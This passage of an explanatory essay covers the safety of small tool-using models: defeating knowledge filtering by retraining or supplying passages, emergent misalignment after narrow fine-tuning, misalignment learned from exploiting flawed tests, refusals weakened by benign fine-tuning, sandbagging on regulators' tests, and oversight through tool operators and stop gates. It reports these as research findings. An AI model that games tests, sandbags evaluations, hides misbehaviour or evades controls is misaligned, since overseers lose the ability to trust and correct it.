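Developers can make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of them once every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. But that is still only about 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

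### Testing the model with its tools

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract supplied. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they did well when they had the abstract because they could still read and use it.

A different method, circuit breaking, protected against this. It trains a model to scramble its internal activity whenever a dangerous subject comes up, so the model also fails to use a passage on that subject. But the protection doesn't last through much further training. The table shows how each defence did against three attacks.

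| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long retraining on related text | Resisted | Failed | Resisted |
| Supplying the relevant passage | Failed | Resisted | Resisted |
| Retraining, then supplying the passage | Failed | Failed | Failed |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can connect a model to a search engine could also use the search engine directly, so the model may add little. This argument is good when the answer is in a single abstract that the person can understand, but weaker when the work involves reading hundreds of papers, reconciling their findings and writing software to test the result, because the model then contributes more than the search does.

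Access to larger models is another problem, because a model like FLyBy never shows them its task. A large model that refuses to help with a dangerous project might still answer ten ordinary technical questions that a small model has derived from that project. Lee and colleagues did not test FLyBy for this, but given its design, the large model's refusals would probably offer limited protection.

Evaluators should therefore test the model together with its tools. If a company runs the model on its own servers, they can test it with the tools the company provides. If the company publishes the weights, evaluators should also test it with the best search engine and programming tools a user could add, both before and after retraining. Deleting a fact from the model's own database gives no protection if the model can find that fact on the web.

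Some abilities can still be used for harm even when a model has neither the facts nor a way to look them up. Merullo and colleagues' edited model lost obscure facts but could still reason logically, and pruned models may keep skills that their developers meant to remove. Programming is the clearest case, because someone who can find a security flaw to repair it can also find one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely linked abilities.

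Small models still fail most tasks that take many tool calls, so they would probably fail at a long harmful project too. But developers are working hard to remove this limitation because it makes the models less useful for everything else. A person could also get around it by doing the planning and giving the model only short tasks.

### Side effects of training a specialist

Training a model for a narrow job can change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this broadly bad behaviour after training on a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

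In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

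The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in each of two training runs. Three others showed it in one run, and the rest did not. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), which is mildly reassuring about small specialists. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also describes the effect as much weaker in Alibaba models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters than in GPT-4o.

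Small models can still become misaligned, and the training data matters a great deal. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which medical fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of about 42 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model and up to 9 per cent in one with 8 billion. The same 32-billion-parameter model had shown no misalignment after training on insecure code. They also cite evidence that the training data need not be harmful, since models have become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in the tests that score their work. This is a risk for any specialist model that learns from automatic checks.

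Stopping training earlier often prevents misalignment. In one run, the largest DeepSeek model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before any misalignment was detectable. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while preserving at least 90 per cent of the skill.

Other remedies may only hide the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour during training as something the user allowed. Each could make a model pass the standard tests, but the bad behaviour returned when the questions included cues from the original training. This matters especially for specialists, because their ordinary work is full of such cues. Testing a coding specialist only with questions about friendship and politics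 could miss the problem.

Narrow training can also make a model worse at refusing harmful requests, even if the training data is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on seven chat models, with three training runs for each model and dataset. Most runs adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and typically raised compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. Training on a similar set of programming instructions weakened refusals in 15 of 21 runs and typically raised compliance by 15 points.

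Training on a specific task usually changed a model's compliance with harmful requests by only a few points, which is encouraging for specialist models. The exception was training on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, which raised one 13-billion-parameter model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Training all of a model's parameters raised compliance further, to between 41 and 84 per cent. Compliance also varied by as much as 26 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a developer has to test the finished model rather than rely on results from an earlier run. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions could also weaken its refusals.

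Filtering has an advantage over refusal training because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a refusal, but it did not restore missing knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Developers can also train a filtered model to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the one trained without medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered model. The model filtered by whole documents did less well because it also refused many ordinary requests.

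### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, states that this presumption is in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July mainly postponed duties for systems in high-risk uses, added prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

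Small models fall far below the threshold. At six operations per parameter per token, the total for Alibaba's 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with its 36 trillion tokens, is

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³.

That is about one twenty-third of the threshold. With the same amount of text, a model would need about 46 billion parameters to reach it. Connecting the model to a search engine, a program for running code or a larger model adds nothing to this total, however much it extends what the model can do. *Beyond Training* notes that the threshold also excludes the computation used to run a model, so a small model that reasons for hours counts the same as one that answers immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and cannot independently check whether anyone has used distillation or fine-tuning to get round the limit.

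Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments use compute as a proxy for capability, and that crossing a threshold can trigger an audit before training begins. Only a few companies can afford such large training runs, and they can also afford the checks, so smaller developers escape the burden. *Beyond Training* likewise calls thresholds a useful way to pick out models for closer examination, but says they cannot govern what happens after training.

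This is a good defence of using the threshold to find the largest models, but not of treating every model below it as safe. Under the Act, the European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the tools the model has access to. But that power covers only general-purpose models, so a narrow specialist may fall outside it.

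Lowering the threshold enough to catch the fraud and disinformation campaigns would also catch much ordinary research and business. Puri found that the campaigns needed less computing power than ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems.

Puri suggests testing what models can do, but this requires expert regulators and up-to-date tests, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. The results would also apply only to the tools the evaluators connected. If a model passes with search alone and the company later lets it run programs, someone has to test the combination again, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed.

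## Does control of the tools give control of the model?

Tools extend what a small model can do, but they also let someone other than its user intervene. If a model can't do its job without a service, whoever runs the service can log the model's requests, limit them, refuse some of them or cut the model off. The operator can do this without access to the model's weights, so the controls still work if someone has copied the model or retrained it to ignore its developer's rules.

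### From AI services to tool AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform particular tasks, instead of one agent doing everything. A system can't perform a task without the necessary information, even if people understand little of its inner workings. Drexler also expected that a system trained with an efficient outside resource would not develop the same ability itself, so it would call a known resource each time it used that ability. Houliston and colleagues' small networks behaved roughly like this, but only when there were too many facts to memorise easily.

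A system's calls to external tools can reveal what it is doing. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request to a service for making nerve poisons should raise an alarm. This works best if one observer sees all the requests. If the system spreads them over ten companies, each sees only some of them.

Drexler thought broad knowledge was compatible with safety as long as each system had a narrow task. He did not claim that any of these controls was sufficient.

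Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, applied similar reasoning to people's use of AI models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can vet users, forbid certain purposes, limit the number of queries, block people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. If it publishes the model, it can't do most of this or take the files back. Leaving something out of the published files may not help either. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the final piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive, but users could find substitutes online. A tool's operator can restrict a model's use of the tool in much the same way as a developer restricts people's use of a model.

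In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that companies should not build artificial general intelligence, which the essay's website defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, on the same website, he instead recommends "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. Developers could combine such systems with ordinary software into a larger system that is both general and capable, while people monitor how the parts work together. A cognitive core connected to tools could be a system of this kind, but only if someone actually controls the connections.

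### Three conditions for control

An operator can control a model through a tool only if three conditions hold:

- The tool is essential to the task.
- The tool has no substitute.
- The operator is willing to refuse harmful requests and able to recognise them.

Agents may not need a tool that seems essential. When Kraishan removed a tool used in a task's standard solution, agents often still reached their usual end state. In some of these runs, the tool may only have supplied information, so its loss would not have shown in the end state.

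Control over a tool weakens quickly when users can turn to other suppliers. If each supplier refuses a harmful request 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a user who can try ten suppliers has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that accepts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If one of the ten never refuses, the user can always get the service.

The table applies the conditions to four tools, with DNA synthesis as the example of a laboratory instrument.

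| Tool | Essential? | No substitute? | Operator willing and able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public search engine | Often | No, it has rivals | Seldom able, as most queries look ordinary |
| Downloadable database | Often | No, any copy will do | No, once the user has a copy |
| DNA synthesis machine | Yes, for making DNA | Partly, as other laboratories have them | Yes, if the laboratory screens orders |
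| Frontier model sold as a service | For hard problems | Partly, as rivals exist | Often willing, but may see only part of the task |

A search company can refuse an openly dangerous query, but most of the queries in a harmful project may look innocent. Someone building a harmful system could also compare companies' terms and switch to a less restrictive service. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for the experiments on false search results in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They chose a commercial search service whose terms placed fewer restrictions on storing and altering results than its competitors' terms did.

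A model can depend completely on a tool without anyone being able to control the model through it. The Cornell lookup model, for example, needs its database to answer factual questions, but a user who has both on a laptop can run them without anyone's permission. The publisher can still withhold updates to the database, which matters for facts that change often, such as share prices, but hardly at all for chemistry.

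Control is stronger over a DNA synthesis machine because a model can't turn text into DNA without one. The order also contains the sequence, so the laboratory can inspect what the customer wants it to make. But this control is weaker if customers can use other machines. Shevlane notes that the machines are becoming more widely available, and that some people have therefore called for manufacturers to build locks into them. If every laboratory screened its orders and every machine had such a lock, all three conditions would hold, but only for making DNA, and the model could still help with the rest of a project.

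A company that sells access to a frontier model can monitor its customers closely. FLyBy would do much worse without the larger models it queries. But those models come from DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, so a user with enough hardware could run a replacement that nobody else controls. The provider also sees only FLyBy's short queries, whereas an orchestrator such as NVIDIA's sends larger parts of a task, which gives the provider more to judge. Since users can train their own model on the answers they receive, a provider's control may weaken over time. Shevlane suggests limiting each user's queries to slow this down.

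The conditions are easiest to meet for actions on one particular thing. The factory's assistant can't make a payment from the factory's account without the bank, no other bank can make that payment, and the bank sees the amount and the recipient. Information is much harder to control, because anyone who has it can pass it on.

### The pressure to remove controls

Controls slow users down, so users have a reason to avoid them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that this kind of pressure will cause any plan to keep AI systems as tools to fail. Gwern's "tool AI" only provides information for people to act on, while an "agent AI" acts on its own.

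Part of the argument is economic. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

With *h* at one half, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. People may also stop being useful for checking the AI's work. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partners' mistakes.

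Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult should learn more efficiently than one that can't. And since an agent can always decline to act, it should never do worse than a tool. This argument only partly fits language models, because they acquire much of their ability by predicting fixed text, before they take any actions. But developers now usually add reinforcement learning, and a cognitive core that decides when to search is already an agent in Gwern's sense. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

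Drexler replies that people want services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that a collection of bounded systems can provide them. Some of these systems could be agents with stable, limited jobs. This is a good answer to the claim that competition requires one agent with open-ended goals, but a weaker one to the pressure to remove human approval, because a driving service that waits for permission at every junction will lose customers to one that doesn't.

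Aguirre accepts that tools would deliver some benefits, including medical ones, more slowly. The benefits of more powerful systems would still be available later, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent, so waiting is the better choice. But a company that expects its rivals to go ahead has less reason to wait.

Automatic checks avoid much of the delay. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, built a gate that every action must pass through before it takes effect, and it added about a millisecond per action. Human approval is harder to reduce. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to limit it by classifying actions by how reversible they are. On 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, their policy would have required 1,904 approvals, or about one for every five calls. A simple rule of asking before every change would have required 1,895. Gwern's economic argument therefore applies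 much more to approval by people than to refusal by software.

### The operator's power over users

The controls that stop a criminal can also be used against lawful users. A search company can log a law firm's queries, and a model provider can refuse lawful work it dislikes or withdraw a service from a competitor. A user whose model stores little knowledge is more vulnerable to this than someone who runs a general model on their own machine.

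Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access, so the power need not stay with the developers. Publishing a model would let each person use it but give them no say in how others do. It also might not help the weak, because an employee can't use surveillance software on the boss even if anyone can download it. Aguirre adds that free alternatives have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google in operating systems. He proposes publicly owned AI and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

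Shevlane is right that publication alone doesn't distribute power equally, but the reply depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and on who runs them. Shevlane suggests denying AI to governments that would use it for repression, but a government that controlled access could deny it to the people it was repressing. Until there are outside rules and a way to appeal, users have good reason to keep local copies of important tools, even though this weakens the operator's control.

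### Misleading results and model size

An operator who can refuse a model's request can also return a false answer, and so can anyone who breaks into the service. A model with little knowledge of its own has less to check that answer against.

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program for running code. They replaced correct results with plausible false ones. On average, the false content reached the final answer in 68.0 per cent of cases with search, 40.1 per cent with summaries and 35.5 per cent with code. The table gives the percentages for three pairs of models.

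| Model | Parameters | Search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 78.9 | 61.4 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 66.0 | 22.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 81.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 77.2 | 28.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 81.9 | 42.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 75.7 | 38.6 | 37.9 |

The larger model usually did better, but often only by a little, and the larger GPT-OSS did slightly worse with code. Size doesn't solve the problem, since even four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, passed along about half of the false search results.

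Knowledge gives models some protection against false tool results. The models were less likely to accept a false result about a fact that never changes than about one that changes quickly, probably because they were more likely to have learned the first kind. This suggests that a cognitive core, which leaves such facts out, would be easier to mislead. But even on questions that they had answered correctly without a tool, the models passed on 56.4 per cent of the false search results. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini answered nearly the same share of questions without search (69.5 and 67.8 per cent), yet Gemini accepted 41.1 per cent of the false results and GPT accepted 72.0 per cent.

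Some models repeated false tool results without a warning even though their reasoning had identified the problem. When a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters gave a false result from the code tool as its answer, its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88 per cent of cases and the correct value in 73 per cent. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that passed on false content included a warning. The models may be more likely to accept false results because they come from a tool. Six of them accepted 40.2 per cent of false calculations from the code tool but only 1.8 per cent when the same outputs came from the user, although the two set-ups differed in other ways.

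*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how models closer in size to a cognitive core handle outdated information, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. When a model's memory held both an old value and the current one, the two smallest models followed the old value half the time, while the two largest almost never did. In another test, the prompt gave the current value from an authoritative source alongside an outdated note. When the note carried misleading signs of being recent, the smallest model followed it 63 per cent of the time and the largest followed it every time. The larger models were better at reading dates, which may be why a wrong date misled them more.

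Telling models to be suspicious helps only a little. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an instruction to verify conflicting results lowered the acceptance of false results from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent for search and from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent for code. Models can also be too suspicious. *Tools Fail* (2024) reports that smaller models mostly erred by trusting a faulty calculator, but after a warning they strongly tended to reject its results. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), 40 to 60 per cent of wrong answers to mathematics problems involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and its tool, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

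Software outside the model can settle such conflicts better than the model can. All four of Hu and Ramachandran's models were almost always right when the conflict had been settled before they read the information. However, the software needs a trustworthy source to settle it, and when a service has been tampered with, that usually means a second, independent source. This second source protects the user from false results, but it also weakens the operator's power to refuse service, because the user can switch to it.

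### When a cutoff does harm

Cutting off a faulty model can hurt the people who rely on it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to schedule drug doses, and the model's mistakes start to cause 6 units of harm a day. The staff no longer know how to work without it, so cutting it off would cause 10. They sensibly leave it running, even though its mistakes continue to harm patients.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define three properties that together prevent this. An agent is obedient if it always shuts down when asked. The person in charge is vigilant if they ask for a shutdown whenever they should expect it to be better than letting the agent continue. The agent is cautious if

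E[U if it shuts down] ≥ 0,

where *U* is the value to the person and 0 is a neutral outcome. The hospital's model may be perfectly obedient and its staff vigilant, but it isn't cautious, since shutting it down gives −10. It has become indispensable. If the hospital kept paper charts and staff trained to use them, a shutdown might give 0, and the staff would ask for one as soon as the mistakes began.

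Carey and Everitt prove that the expected value can't be negative if all three properties hold. A vigilant person lets the agent continue only when continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping a cautious agent does no harm on average.

An operator can cut off a tool without the model's cooperation. Doing so still requires just as much caution, and the operator may be badly placed to judge how much is needed. For example, a company that suspends an account for suspicious queries may not know that the account belongs to a hospital.

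### Stopping safely

Cutting off a model's tools does not necessarily stop it safely. Suppose the factory's assistant controls a furnace for hardening steel, using an outside service to calculate the temperatures, and the operator cuts off the service while the furnace is heating. If the model just stops sending instructions, the furnace keeps heating. The model may also carry on with invented temperatures, as some models did when Kaynar and colleagues' tools failed.

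For agents that act through software, Khan lists four things a stop should guarantee:

- While an action is waiting for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When work resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the person in charge has seen that the agent has stopped, nothing more takes effect.

Khan tested six widely used programs for running agents and found that their stop features fell short of these guarantees. Khan's own gate enforced them as long as every action went through it. The condition about substitutes applies here too, since a gate can't stop an action that takes another route.

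Stopping safely also depends on the model. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) counts an interruption as safe if the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued work, saves its place, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. Agents can also stop on their own. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios and found that telling them to quit when necessary made them considerably safer and only slightly less helpful. But quitting is unsafe if it leaves a hazard unattended, such as an overheating furnace.

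Undoing what the model has already done is harder than stopping the model. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person in charge must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. Even then, a restoration can destroy later work. In one of their tests, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but also erased a row that someone else had since added.

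A designer who wants a safe stop therefore has to specify much more than an off switch.

| What to specify | Example for the furnace |
|---|---|
| Who can order a stop, and how | The shift manager, using a switch that bypasses the model and the network |
| What must stop, and how quickly | New settings at once, queued settings within a second |
| The safe state | Burner off, cooling fan on |
| What maintains that state if every outside service fails | A thermostat and timer on the furnace itself |
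| What to undo, and when not to | Restore the previous settings, unless someone has changed them since |
| What the model may still do | Read the temperature and report which steps it finished |
| Who can restart it, and after what checks | The shift manager, after inspecting the furnace and the unfinished steps |

Aguirre would also require a justified numerical estimate of the probability that the safeguards fail. Engineers can estimate this for a thermostat, and they can prove simple properties of short programs, such as one that turns off a burner. They can't yet do the same for a language model, so the furnace should be able to reach its safe state without relying on one.
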